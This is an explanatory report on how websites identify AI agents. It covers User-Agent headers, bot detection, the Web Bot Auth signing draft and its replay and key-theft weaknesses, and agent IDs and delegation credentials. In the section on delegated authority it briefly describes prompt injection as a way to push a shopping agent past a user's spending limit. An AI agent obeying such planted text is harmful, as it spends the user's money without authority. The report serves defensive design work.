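# Identity signals for AI agents and what the absence of a signal should mean

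## Identity signals, detection and silence

An identity signal is anything a party sends so that others can tell who or what it is. Examples include a soldier's uniform, the number shown on a ringing telephone and the coded radio reply of a military aircraft. Software driven by AI models now visits websites, compares prices and pays for goods on people's behalf. Engineers have designed several identity signals for this software, but sending them is voluntary, and many honest visitors send none. Website operators therefore have to decide what to conclude about a visitor that sends no signal, and how to treat it. Air forces, coastguards and email providers faced the same problem earlier.

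On Black Friday, an online shop's server receives an unsigned request to open the checkout page for a pair of headphones. Exactly the same text could come from four different sources. A customer may have clicked a button, or told an AI assistant to find the headphones for under $200 and buy them. A rival may be running a scraper, a program that copies prices page by page and goes as far as the checkout to learn the delivery charge. Or a thief may be testing stolen card numbers.

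AI agents now shop online, filling the cart, entering payment details and checking out. Forter, which sells fraud prevention to merchants, reports on its live data page *Agentic BFCM* (2026) that agents placed 197 times as many orders over the Black Friday period as in the 2025 peak season. Agents still accounted for less than 1% of transactions over Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026).

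In this report, an agent is software driven by an AI model that acts on websites or services towards a goal. The operator is the company or person that runs the agent, and the user is the person or organisation it acts for. The site is the website or service that receives the agent's request and decides how to treat it. In the example, the shopper is the user, the company behind the assistant is the operator and the shop is the site. Someone who runs an agent on a home computer is both operator and user. Technical documents often use "agent" for any program that makes web requests, including ordinary browsers. "Bot" is an everyday word for any automated visitor, and a crawler is a bot that fetches pages in bulk, usually for a search engine or to train an AI model.

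### Names, addresses and robots.txt

Every web request can carry a few lines of descriptive text called headers. One of them, the User-Agent, names the software that sent the request. The term is older than AI agents. A browser is called a "user agent" because it acts for the person using it. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues) includes an example User-Agent header for a crawler called ExampleBot, which contains the crawler's name, its version and the address of a page describing its purpose.

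The User-Agent is free text that any client can copy, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*. Copying it to pass for someone else is the simplest form of spoofing. Honest programs may also present themselves as other software. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft before the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes the internet's technical standards, Meunier and Major (2026) note that an agent may drive the browser Chromium and present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly. Figures from June 2026 in TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) are consistent with this, as 78.6% of bot traffic was presented as coming from the Chrome browser, compared with 68.3% of human traffic.

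An IP address, the number to which the network delivers the reply, is harder to fake, because a visitor who gives a false one never receives the page. But it belongs to a connection, not to a person or company. Everyone in an office may share one address, and so may thousands of customers of a VPN, a service that relays their traffic. Cloud companies rent the same addresses to one tenant after another. An agent's operator can publish a list of the addresses it uses, but Meunier and Major find little that ties such a list to whoever is renting the machines. Buying a dedicated block of addresses is expensive, and the block may come with a bad reputation from its previous holder. In *Web Bot Authentication Use Cases* (Needham and Craig, 2025), two BBC engineers told an IETF meeting that few bot makers publish their addresses and that most run their bots on the big clouds.

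The third old instrument, robots.txt, works in the other direction. In this file, a site lists the pages that each named crawler may fetch. Martijn Koster devised the scheme in 1994. A crawler looks for the group of rules under the name it has chosen for itself and follows them. If there is none, it follows the group marked with an asterisk, and if that is missing too, no rules apply. The scheme works only if the crawler looks itself up under its true name and then obeys. Koster and colleagues write that crawlers "are requested to honor" the rules, which "are not a form of access authorization". In July 2025, about 23% of requests to the BBC's main website came from bots, despite robots.txt entries meant to keep them away. Needham and Craig warned that the figure was hard to establish because the BBC could not identify bots accurately.

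### From a claim to a proof

Anyone can type any name into a User-Agent line, so it doesn't prove identity. Proof has to be something that only the rightful holder of the name could have produced, such as a public-key signature. The signer's software generates two linked numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that the signer publishes. To sign a message, the software condenses it into a short number, called the digest, and combines the digest with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone who has the public key can test the signature against the message, and the test succeeds only if the holder of the private key signed that exact message.

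An example with small numbers in RSA, one of the oldest schemes, shows how this is possible. Suppose the public key is the pair (33, 3), the private key is 7, and the digest of the message is 4.

- To sign, raise the digest to the power of the private key and keep the remainder after dividing by 33. Since 4⁷ = 16,384, the remainder is 16, and 16 is the signature.
- To check, raise the signature to the power 3 and again keep the remainder after dividing by 33. Since 16³ = 4,096, the remainder is 4, which matches the digest.

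If somebody alters the message in transit and its digest becomes 5, the check still yields 4, so the two don't match and the check fails. With numbers this small, a forger could factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the private key. Real RSA keys have hundreds of digits, and the scheme depends on factoring numbers of that size being impractical.

A signature has a large advantage over a password because the receiver never learns the secret. If an operator gave the same password to every site its agent visits, any of those sites could impersonate the agent at the others. A site that holds only the public key can check the agent's signatures but not create them.

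Web Bot Auth is a draft internet standard for automated clients to sign their web requests. Each signed request includes a web address where the site can find the signer's public key. Until the site has fetched the key and checked the signature, that address is what Meunier and Major call "a claim rather than an identity". A request without such a signature is unsigned, whether a person or a program sent it.

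### Signals that need cooperation, and detection that does not

The User-Agent and the signature are cooperative signals, meaning they work only if the sender chooses to send them. Detection doesn't depend on the sender's cooperation. Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for a large number of websites. Its *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) sorts the available information by how the site gets it. A visitor cannot avoid sending some of it, such as the IP address, and volunteers some, such as the User-Agent or a login. The server records the rest itself, such as the time the request arrived.

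Detection combines the unavoidable traces with behaviour over many requests. IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft proposal, lists typical grounds for suspecting a bot: a high volume of requests, very short gaps between them, and an apparent attempt to retrieve the whole site. These are inferences and can be wrong. If one address sends ten times as many requests as any other, a site may block it, or may guess that it belongs to a VPN with many users and raise the limit, say from 10 requests a second to 100. Cloudflare gives both responses as examples, and the request count doesn't show which is right. People who use screen readers, or whose employers route all staff traffic through a security proxy, can also produce patterns unlike those of an ordinary browser.

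The opposite error matters more for the shop. An agent that buys one pair of headphones makes only a handful of requests, which gives volume-based tests little data. Cloudflare sees no meaningful difference between an AI assistant that books concert tickets and a person who books them by hand.

Many sites do not stop even plain automation. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the security company DataDome sent ten automated test visitors to each of 21,491 sites, and 65.3% of the sites let all ten through. DataDome sells bot protection, so it has a commercial interest in this finding. Its test also counted only admissions, so it could not distinguish sites that detected the visitors and chose to admit them from sites that detected nothing. A lack of any defence probably still explains a good part of the result, since TechnologyChecker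 found a bot-defence product on only about 19% of the 29.9 million business domains it examined in September 2026.

Detection also reduces users' privacy. The details that help a site recognise a suspicious client also help it recognise a particular customer, and companies can use them for targeted advertising.

### Unidentified, automated, hostile

Discussions of web traffic often confuse three judgements. A request is "unidentified" if the site cannot tell who sent it, "automated" if a program generated it, and "hostile" if the sender intends harm. Any of these can be true without the others.

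A human shopper who hasn't logged in is unidentified but harmless. The shopper's agent may be just as unidentified and harmless, though it is automated. A search engine's crawler is automated, usually identified, and welcome at most shops. A thief may be a person typing by hand, and if the thief has logged in with a stolen password, the shop's records will show a known customer. As Cloudflare puts it, "There are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans." Scrapers are harder to classify because they break nothing and steal no money, but the BBC, which licenses its journalism, complains that uncontrolled scraping undermines that business.

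Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) introduced a system that keeps checking whether bots with a confirmed identity respect robots.txt and slow down when a server replies that they have sent too many requests. Cloudflare said it did this because identity alone does not guarantee responsible behaviour.

The middle judgement, "automated", has the best-known statistics. Bots made 35.49% of all web requests in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.13% a year earlier, according to figures TechnologyChecker took on 1 October 2026 from Cloudflare Radar, Cloudflare's public traffic data. The 35.49% figure is provisional. PPC Land's *US sends 53.5% of global bot traffic, Decodo analysis finds* also cites Cloudflare Radar but gives a much higher share, 57.4% in the week to 5 June 2026. That figure counts only requests for HTML pages, the documents that hold a page's text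 and layout. The gap would make sense if people's browsers also request every image and script on a page while many bots request only the text.

Both numbers depend on detection, since many bots do not announce themselves. On 24 September 2026 the bot share of all requests jumped by about two points, on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker suspects that the jump came from a change in what Cloudflare classifies as automated rather than a change in visitors.

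None of these figures shows how much bot traffic is hostile. Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Traffic Worldwide* defines bot traffic as any non-human traffic. This includes bots that send spam or try stolen passwords, as well as search crawlers and programs that check whether a site is still running, which FlowingData's *Bots account for almost a third of web traffic* (2025), quoting Cloudflare, lists among the "good" bots. About half of the crawling in the June figures gathered material to train AI models. Shopping agents are a small part of the total, and nobody can tell from it how much of the traffic comes from thieves.

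### What a site believes and what it does

Suppose the shop's best estimate is that an unsigned request has a 5% chance of being fraudulent. To decide whether to accept the order, the shop needs a default rule as well as this belief. A default rule is what a receiver does with a party it cannot identify, and it depends on both the belief and the stakes.

A rough calculation shows how. Let the goods sell for a price P and cost the shop C, and let p be the probability that the buyer is a thief. An honest sale earns P − C. A fraudulent one loses the goods, worth C, because the shop has to refund the payment. The expected profit is

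(1 − p)(P − C) − pC = (1 − p)P − C,

and this is positive as long as p is smaller than (P − C)/P, the shop's profit margin. If the $200 headphones cost the shop $180, the margin is 10% and a 5% risk of fraud is worth taking. On a gift card with a margin of 2% the same shop should turn the same buyer away. It believes exactly the same thing about the buyer in both cases. (The sum leaves out bank fees, and the chance that a refused customer never comes back.)

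Some refusals involve no belief about the visitor. A server that can handle 100 requests a second and receives 200 has to drop half of them, and without other information it may as well drop them at random. Another reason to refuse is advertising income. A publisher that depends on advertising needs people to see the ads, so an agent that reads the page for its user may cost the publisher money even if the agent's purpose is honest. PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Agents From Ad-Supported Pages* (2026) reports that Cloudflare now blocks AI agents, but not search crawlers, by default on pages that carry ads.

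A count of refusals is a poor measure of how many visitors were hostile, or even of how many the sites considered hostile. According to TechnologyChecker, the share of crawler requests that received an error reply rose from 14.39% in the third quarter of 2025 to 37.26% a year later. Some of those replies meant that a page did not exist. Sites may have sent the rest because they feared an attack, wanted to limit bandwidth costs or wanted to be paid.

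## What a signed web request proves

Suppose the shopper's AI assistant, whose operator owns the domain assistant.example, uses Web Bot Auth to sign a request for a page at shop.example. The two companies have never dealt with each other, so Web Bot Auth has to work without a shared password or account. Rijo describes it as a thin layer on top of RFC 9421, a general standard for signing web messages that the IETF published in February 2024. RFC 9421 lets signers choose which parts of a message to sign and doesn't specify where the receiver should look for the key. Web Bot Auth specifies both for automated visitors to websites.

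The signed request might look like this, with the long values shortened:

```
GET /headphones HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://assistant.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig");
                 created=1795791600;
                 expires=1795791660;
                 keyid="7Qm2...";
                 tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:k3Vd...:
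```

The top two lines are an ordinary request for a page. Web Bot Auth adds the three headers below, and the label "sig" links those headers.

- **Signature-Agent** holds the web address under which the operator publishes its public keys.
- **Signature-Input** lists, in brackets, the parts of the request that the agent signed. Here they are the name of the site ("@authority", which is shop.example) and the Signature-Agent header. Every agent must sign that header, together with either the site's name or the full address of the page.
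- **created** and **expires** are times, counted in seconds since the start of 1970. This signature is valid for one minute, from 15:00 to 15:01 UTC on Black Friday 2026.
- **keyid** is a fingerprint that the software computes from the public key. The site uses it to pick the right key if the operator publishes several.
- **tag** marks the signature as a Web Bot Auth signature, so that the site can ignore signatures made for other purposes.
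- **Signature** holds the signature itself.

To produce the signature, the agent's software writes the signed parts out as a short text:

```
"@authority": shop.example
"signature-agent";key="sig": "https://assistant.example"
"@signature-params": (the contents of Signature-Input)
```

It then signs this text with the operator's private key but does not send the text. The shop rebuilds the text from the request it receives and checks the signature against that version, so the check fails if any signed part has changed. The last line of the text includes the times, so nobody can extend a signature's validity by editing "expires".

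### Finding the key

The shop needs the public key for the test. It takes the address in Signature-Agent and requests the key directory, a file at a fixed location on that domain ending in "http-message-signatures-directory". The example directory in Meunier and Major's draft has a single entry, which contains the key, its fingerprint, the signature scheme, and the start and end dates of the thirty days for which the key is valid. The shop looks for the entry whose fingerprint matches the keyid in the request.

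The shop fetches the directory over HTTPS, which encrypts the traffic and requires the server to prove that it controls its domain name, so an impostor cannot substitute a different list of keys. The shop keeps a copy and uses it to check later requests. In most deployments, Rijo writes, a company that filters traffic for many sites does this work and uses one copy for all of them.

Fetching the file carries some risk because a stranger has chosen the address. An attacker could enter the address of a machine inside the shop's network, or of a server that sends an enormous file very slowly. Meunier and Major recommend limiting the download's size and duration and blocking internal addresses. They also advise operators not to require a signature to fetch the directory, since the shop would otherwise need to prove its own identity before it could check the agent's.

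A shop that looks up stored keys by fingerprint alone can attribute a request to the wrong operator. Suppose a fraudster publishes a key at fraudster.example and sends the shop a signed request, so that the shop stores the key. The fraudster then signs a second request with the same key but enters assistant.example in the Signature-Agent header. The shop finds the stored key, the signature check succeeds, and the shop records a visit from assistant.example. The assistant's operator cannot notice, because the shop never contacted its directory. The draft therefore requires sites to store each key with the address it came from and to look up the pair.

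At an IETF meeting in Montréal in November 2025, Jonathan Hoyland pointed out that anyone can host someone else's public key at their own address, according to the meeting notes (IETF, 2025). Someone who copies a public key can't sign requests with it. They also can't change a request signed by the real holder to point to their own address, because the signature covers the Signature-Agent header. The draft also recommends that a directory sign its replies with every key it lists, which shows that whoever assembled the list holds the private keys.

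### What a valid signature establishes

If the test succeeds, the shop knows that someone holding the private key for a public key published at assistant.example signed the listed parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that this reveals nothing about who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request.

The operator remains unknown because anyone can register a domain and publish a key there. A fraudster who registers a domain nearly identical to a famous assistant's can produce valid signatures. The check shows only that whoever controls the domain listed the key at the time of the fetch. The shop has to find out by other means whether that is the company it has in mind.

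A sender with bad intentions can also produce a valid signature. The thief with the stolen card numbers could put a key on a new domain and sign every request. A signature also doesn't show that a user authorised the request, because the protocol does not identify the user. The shop learns that the request came from assistant.example, but not which of the assistant's customers wanted headphones, or whether any of them did. This is partly deliberate. Meunier and Major advise against giving individual people their own keys, because sites could use the keys to track them.

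Two signatures on one request do not necessarily prove that one signer authorised the other. In an example from the draft, Alice's agent uses a remote browser, which runs on another company's computers. The agent signs the request, and the remote browser adds a signature that covers the agent's. The site can conclude that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

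A signature lets the shop tell that it is dealing with the same party as last time. Suppose assistant.example has placed 400 signed orders and two of them were fraudulent, a rate of 0.5%. If the shop estimates that 5% of orders from unsigned buyers are fraudulent, it has a reason to sell the assistant a gift card with a 2% margin while refusing the same card to an unknown visitor. That reason comes from the shop's own records, and the signature ensures that those records are about one party and that nobody else can use its reputation.

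At the Montréal meeting, Alissa Cooper questioned whether sites care about a bot's identity or only use it as a proxy for behaviour, and she called it a poor proxy for good behaviour. Her objection is strongest for visitors the site has never seen, because a valid signature from a new address comes with no record of past behaviour. It is weaker for regular visitors, but even a long record can't guarantee the good behaviour of a service with thousands of users, because any of them may be the first to misuse it.

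### Copied requests

The signature in the example covers the name of the shop and nothing else about the request. Anyone who sees the three headers can attach them to a different request to the same shop, and the test will succeed until the signature expires. This is called a replay. For example, someone could copy the headers from a request to view headphones and attach them to an order for ten pairs.

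HTTPS hides the headers from outsiders on the network, so only someone who handles the decrypted request or can read a log of it, such as a company that filters traffic for the shop, could copy them. A dishonest shop could not use the headers at another shop, because the signature is specific to the first shop's site.

An agent can limit what a copier can do by signing more parts of the request. In the table below, "method" means the kind of request (GET asks for a page, POST submits data), "path" is the part of the address after the site's name, and "body" is the submitted data, such as an order form.

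| Parts the agent signs | What a copier can send before expiry |
|---|---|
| Site name | Any request to that site |
| Site name, method and path | The same kind of request to the same page, with other search terms or another body |
| Method and full address | The same request with another body |
| Method, full address and a digest of the body | The same request again |

The agent only has to sign the site name, and it may sign the full address instead. To protect the body, it must also add and sign a Content-Digest header, which contains a digest of the submitted data. Meunier and Major leave this optional because most automated traffic consists of GET requests, and because an agent would have to hold the whole body in memory before sending it. This makes sense for crawlers, but it can leave the most important part of a shopping agent's request unsigned, since the quantity and delivery address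 are usually in the body of a POST request.

Even when the agent signs the entire request, someone who copies it can place the same order twice. The usual remedy is a nonce, a random value that the agent uses only once. The site remembers each nonce and rejects a request that repeats one. This is harder for a site with many servers, because two copies may reach different servers at the same moment. The servers therefore need a shared record that they check and update in a single step. The draft lets each site decide whether to check nonces. Rijo reports that Cloudflare does not check for repeated nonces and instead advises agents to let their signatures expire after about a minute. The draft recommends a maximum of 24 hours, but a signature that lasts that long works much like a password until it expires.

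In October 2025 the engineers Patton and Hoyland told another IETF group that RFC 9421 signatures might not be secure enough for this use. They proposed a stronger fix, tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, so that a copy sent over another connection would fail. The September 2026 draft does not require this.

### Replacing keys and dropping names

Operators should replace their keys from time to time, which is called key rotation. The operator adds the new key to the directory before using it and removes the old one after it expires. The shop identifies the agent by the directory's address rather than by the key, so its records on assistant.example still apply after the key changes.

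Rotation is also the only remedy if someone steals a private key, and it can be slow. Web Bot Auth has no revocation, so an operator can't tell sites that a key is no longer good. Suppose the shop fetches the directory at 11:00 and keeps its copy for a day, as the draft's example directory allows. At noon the operator discovers the theft and deletes the key. The shop keeps accepting the thief's signatures until 11:00 the next morning. Meunier and Major name short signature lifetimes as the only faster measure, but these help only against copied signatures, because a thief who has the private key can sign new requests with fresh times. Operators could let sites keep the directory for only a few minutes, but then sites would have to fetch it far more often, and a short outage would do more damage.

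An operator can also abandon an address and start again under another. The draft includes nothing to prevent this, and Meunier and Major write that the protocol is for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests". The draft allows a key file to be anywhere on a domain, so one domain can supply many identities. A shop that blocks a fraudster's address therefore achieves little, because the fraudster can return the next day with a clean record. But a good record takes time to build, and an operator loses it by changing its address. Signatures are therefore more useful for giving known visitors better treatment than for keeping bad ones out.

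### Failed lookups and missing keys

Meunier and Major distinguish three results of the shop's check. A request is "verified" if the signature and key pass every test, "invalid" if any test fails, and "unverified" if the shop cannot get enough information to decide, for example because the operator's server is down.

An invalid signature does not prove forgery. An intermediary may have reordered the search terms in the address, which breaks a signature over the full address, and an agent whose clock is wrong may send signatures that appear to have expired.

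Under the draft, the shop must not attribute the request to the address in Signature-Agent if the directory doesn't load or if it loads without the key. The two cases differ when the shop has stored the key from an earlier visit. If the directory loads without the key, the operator has removed the key and the shop must delete its copy, so a stolen or outdated key eventually stops working. If the directory doesn't load, the shop has learned nothing about the key and must keep its copy.

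Without this rule, every shop that tried to refresh its copy of an operator's keys during an outage would delete them and stop recognising the operator's agents, even though nothing was wrong with the agents. An attacker could cause the same problem by overloading the directory server. Meunier and Major also warn sites to expect such failures in clusters, because one broken directory affects every request that names it. They suggest that a site remember a failed fetch for at most five minutes before trying again, and that it treat "unverified" as one piece of information among several, not as a pass or a fail.

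### Asking for a signature

A site can also ask for a signature that it did not receive. It refuses the request with status code 403 ("Forbidden") and adds an Accept-Signature header that lists the parts it wants signed. An agent that understands the header can sign those parts and try again. The shop, for example, might let anyone view its products but ask for a signature over the full address, the body and a nonce when an order arrives. If a site notices that someone has used a signature or nonce more often than it permits, it can answer with code 429 ("Too Many Requests") and ask for a new signature.

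An agent that has a key can respond to the shop's request for a signature by signing. An ordinary browser has no key, so a human customer who receives the same reply sees only an error page. An agent that doesn't sign fails in the same way, so the shop can't use this mechanism to separate people from bots without turning away its human customers. Meunier and Major let each site decide how to treat unsigned requests, and they add that a missing signature is not evidence about the sender.

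### Cloudflare's lists

The protocol leaves sites to decide which signers to trust. The working group's charter, on IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, excludes reputation, user identification, and methods for distinguishing non-participating bots from people. Cloudflare partly fills this gap with two lists.

The older list contains "verified bots", typically search engine crawlers, that Cloudflare has vetted and that disclose their identity and purpose. Since July 2025, operators have been able to use Web Bot Auth signatures to show that traffic comes from a listed bot. A valid signature alone is not enough, because operators must first register their key directory with Cloudflare.

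In August 2025 Cloudflare added a list of "signed agents". Lee's *The age of agents* gives three conditions for being listed. End users, not a single company, generally direct the agent. The platform that runs the agent signs its requests, and Cloudflare checks the signatures. The agent complies with Cloudflare's policy for signed agents. The first four entries were OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, and the remote browser services Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

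Two of Cloudflare's own products illustrate the difference between a signed agent and a verified bot. Browser Rendering is a remote browser that customers can use for their own purposes, so it counts as a signed agent but not a verified bot. URL Scanner, a service that inspects web addresses, runs on Browser Rendering but is a verified bot because one known team directs all its traffic. It signs with its own key, so sites can tell its requests from those of other Browser Rendering customers.

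With a signed agent, the site knows the platform but not the person giving the instructions. If one user of a remote browser tests stolen cards, a site that blocks the platform's signature also blocks every honest user. Cloudflare introduced a partial solution in November 2026. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a coded user number now lets sites act against one account behind a shared agent.

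Signing does not help an agent pass as human. According to Lee, Cloudflare always gives Browser Rendering's signed traffic a bot score of 1, which means it is almost certainly automated. The signature allows a site to make an exception for that traffic.

### From proposal to draft standard

Cloudflare proposed the scheme on 15 May 2025. It argued that secret tokens were impractical because developers would need a separate one for every website. Thibault Meunier, a Cloudflare engineer, submitted the first draft to the IETF that month, and Sandor Major of Google later joined as co-author.

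Cloudflare began accepting signatures for verified bots on 1 July 2025, without waiting for the IETF. On the same day, it opened a trial of a service that lets sites charge crawlers for each page. Rijo observes that a site can charge a crawler only if it knows which crawler is making the request. Cloudflare therefore had a commercial reason to want the standard, which doesn't weaken the cryptography but helps explain why the company moved quickly.

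The IETF approved a working group on 23 October 2025 and gave it until April 2026 to finish the main specifications. At the group's meeting in Montréal twelve days later, Eric Rescorla, Martin Thomson and Brian Campbell asked the group to define the problem before discussing solutions. Rescorla argued that the aim should be to protect sites from heavy traffic without harming anonymous browsing. Meunier conceded that the proposal had jumped to a solution. The chairs dropped the detailed presentations, and one of them, David Schinazi, acknowledged that many people in the room disagreed with the group's charter, according to the IETF notes.

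The group had not adopted any document by the April deadline or by a second deadline in August, which was for advice on running the system. Meunier and Major renamed their draft in June 2026, and the group discussed it in July alongside a proposal for anonymous bot authentication, according to the IETF (2026) agenda. In August, Meunier and Major merged the draft with a separate one on key directories and changed its intended status from informational to a full standard. The August revisions also made the directory's address the agent's identity, instead of the key, and added the rules on failed lookups and unsigned requests.

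The working group adopted the draft on 1 September 2026, about ten months after the group was formed. This is the latest known version, and it expires on 5 March 2027 unless a newer one replaces it. The group may still change any of the draft's rules. Google calls its use of the protocol experimental and advises sites to keep checking network addresses by default, with signatures as a supplement.

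Identifying AI agents was a recurring theme at the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco, according to *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026). Much of that discussion took place in groups that deal with delegation, meaning whom an agent acts for and what that person has allowed it to do.

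## Agent IDs, delegated authority and declared intent

A Web Bot Auth signature identifies the domain that published the key, which usually belongs to the agent's operator. That may not be enough when something goes wrong. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to book a long weekend in Lisbon for at most $1,500. The assistant buys flights for $700 and starts a helper agent to find a hotel. It doesn't tell the helper that only $800 is left, and the helper books a non-refundable room for $1,100. The trip now costs $1,800, and the user disputes the hotel's charge.

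Flanagan uses a similar over-budget trip to explain why anyone would want to identify an agent. Knowing who took part, what authority each party had and what each did would help decide who bears the loss. But "the agent's identity" could refer to at least six things, and the hotel would learn something different from each.

| What the hotel can identify | What it learns about the booking | What remains open |
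|---|---|---|
| Model | Which AI model chose the room | Which company was using the model |
| Software | Which version of the booking program ran | Why the same version works for other customers |
| Instance | Which run to look up in the operator's logs | Whether the user had allowed $1,100 |
| Sub-agent | That the helper placed the order | Who started the helper |
| Operator | Which company to contact or block | Which of its customers is involved |
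| User | Whose money the helper spent | Whether the user or the software made the mistake |

Even all six together would not settle the dispute, because none of them includes the $1,500 limit.

The difference between a program and one running copy of it came up at the IETF's November 2026 meeting, in a joint session that included the group responsible for OAuth, the standard behind the "allow this app to see your calendar" button. According to Flanagan, the standards community has not always been precise about which of the two an OAuth identifier names. The distinction matters more for AI agents because, as *AI Identity* (2026) points out, the same prompt can lead to different actions each time.

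*Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes treating the program itself as the identity. A cryptographic proof shows that a particular, unaltered program ran, and a biometric check ties the program to its operator. The proof would reveal whether someone had replaced the helper's code, but in the Lisbon case the helper ran the right code with an incomplete instruction.

### What an agent ID would contain

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, proposed giving every instance its own ID. They define an instance as roughly one chat session, with its user and its history. The ID has two parts: an identifier, which is a unique string, and attributes, which can be any information about the instance. In the simplest version, the identifier consists of a code for the system followed by a code for the session. The proposal suggests three attributes to start with:

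- a system card, the developer's document on what the system can do and how it performed in tests
- a database of past incidents involving the system
- links to the IDs of the instances that created this one, and of those it has created

The links would be the most useful attribute in the Lisbon case. An investigator could follow them from the helper to the assistant, then to the session in which the user set the limit. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts many sub-agents, through several operators, to make scam phone calls. The police could use the links to trace the calls back to that first agent. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might also find it through IP addresses and warrants, so IDs might only save time. A user can also break the links by copying the text of one session into a new one, or by choosing an operator that issues no IDs.

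The operator would normally issue the ID, since it can see when a user opens a new session. It would also have to decide when an instance becomes a different one. If a user regenerates an answer and continues both conversations, Chan and colleagues would give the two branches separate IDs with a link to their common ancestor. People who run agents on their own computers have no operator to do this. The paper suggests an automated system for issuing their IDs, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues websites the certificates they need for HTTPS. Without such a system, these users could be locked out of any service that requires an ID.

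An attacker could alter an ID in transit, which encryption prevents, or forge one in an operator's name, which signatures prevent. An attacker could also attach a genuine ID to a different agent, and preventing this requires a cryptographic link between the ID and each message the agent sends. An ID that resists all three attacks can still be inaccurate. Chan and colleagues note that by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card.

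### Why anyone would use one

An operator gains little by being the first to issue IDs. According to the 2024 paper, the pressure to issue them is likely to come from others. Governments could require IDs for large financial transactions, online services could set lower rate limits for agents without IDs, and large companies could refuse to deal with those agents. HTTPS spread in a similar way. No central authority enforced it, but it became normal after browsers began to warn people about sites that lacked it.

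The comparison is only partly convincing, because a browser can tell whether a website uses HTTPS, but a site often can't tell whether a visitor without an ID is an agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that sites which also serve ordinary programs would find it hard to require IDs, because those programs have none. It also notes that an ID is useful only if other parties recognise it, whereas a tool for undoing an agent's mistakes helps even if few others adopt it. The 2024 paper recommended limited experiments and said that services should still admit agents without IDs.

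*Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds two things an ID could carry. One is a link to a person or company that can be held legally responsible for the agent, much as a licence plate links a car to its registered owner. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. The other is a certificate in which a third party vouches for some property of the agent, such as the tools it can use or how much it may do without human review.

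TRUSTe's privacy seals are a discouraging precedent for certificates. The company, now TrustArc, certified websites' privacy policies, often without any checks. A 2009 study by Edelman, which the paper cites, found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Chan and colleagues call this adverse selection. A seal that is easy to get appeals most to sites that visitors would otherwise distrust.

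Agent cards are a simpler device from Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google introduced in 2025 so that agents from different companies could pass tasks to each other. A card is a file in which an operator publishes an agent's name, provider, web address, skills and accepted login methods. It describes a service rather than a single run, so a hotel-booking agent would have the same card for every customer. The operator can sign the card, but the signature doesn't show that the agent has the skills listed. The card also doesn't specify what the agent may do for a particular user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a report for the OpenID Foundation, a login standards body, finds that A2A leaves many questions about authorisation unanswered, especially how to restrict agents further down a delegation chain.

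### Credentials for delegated authority

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a delegation credential that would let services verify that a visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific user, and that the user has permitted the action. The credential contains the agent's identity and properties, its permissions and their limits, information about the user, and signatures for verifying all of this. It extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the login standard built on OAuth, so services could reuse much of what they already have.

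South and colleagues discuss using an agent to buy a flight. The user could type a credit card number into the prompt and tell the agent to stay within a budget, but the budget would then hold only as long as the AI model followed that instruction. An attacker could get around it through prompt injection, planting text that the agent mistakes for an instruction. South and colleagues would instead have the booking service store the card and enforce the spending limit.

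A credential can also describe what an agent can't do. In another of the paper's examples, a doctor uses a text-only agent that logs into a patient portal with ordinary credentials. The portal gives it everything, including a specialist's video assessment, which the agent can't process. The agent bases its diagnosis on the text alone, and the doctor overlooks the standard caveat at the end. If the credential had listed the limitation, the portal could have prompted a person to review the video.

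Many agents today simply use their user's login, and the site's records then show that the user did everything. South's report for the OpenID Foundation calls this impersonation and recommends access tokens that name both parties. A token is a piece of data that a program presents to a service to show what it may do. The main contents of the helper's token might look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "user-5521",
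  "act": { "sub": "assistant.example/hotel-helper" },
  "scope": "book-hotel",
  "exp": 1796400000
}
```

The "sub" line identifies the user who gave permission, and the "act" line identifies the agent using it. The "scope" line gives the permitted activity, and the "exp" line gives the time the permission ends, here 16:00 UTC on 4 December 2026. The user appears only as a code. Flanagan points out that a service can establish an agent's authority without knowing who granted it.

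Such tokens work best within a single company. *AI Identity* reports that standards bodies have mostly treated agents as workloads, or programs running on an organisation's machines, and given them the same kind of certificates. South considers this the most likely pattern for businesses in the near term. But these identities depend on control of the machines, so a hotel in Lisbon cannot directly check one issued inside the assistant's data centre. *AI Identity* describes three other models: an identity derived from the user's login, a federation of organisations that accept each other's credentials, and an agent that holds its own keys and can prove its identity to anyone.

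An agent that clicks through a website in a browser can bypass all of this, because it never presents a token. It then looks like an ordinary customer to the hotel.

### Passing authority to a helper

When the assistant starts the helper, it has to pass on some of its authority, but no more than it has left. Engineers call this narrowing of authority "attenuation". The hotel must be able to check every step of the delegation back to the user, because a valid token from the helper alone wouldn't show that the assistant was entitled to issue it. *Agent Delegation Profile* (Hassan, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, sets out rules that each link in such a chain must satisfy relative to the one before it.

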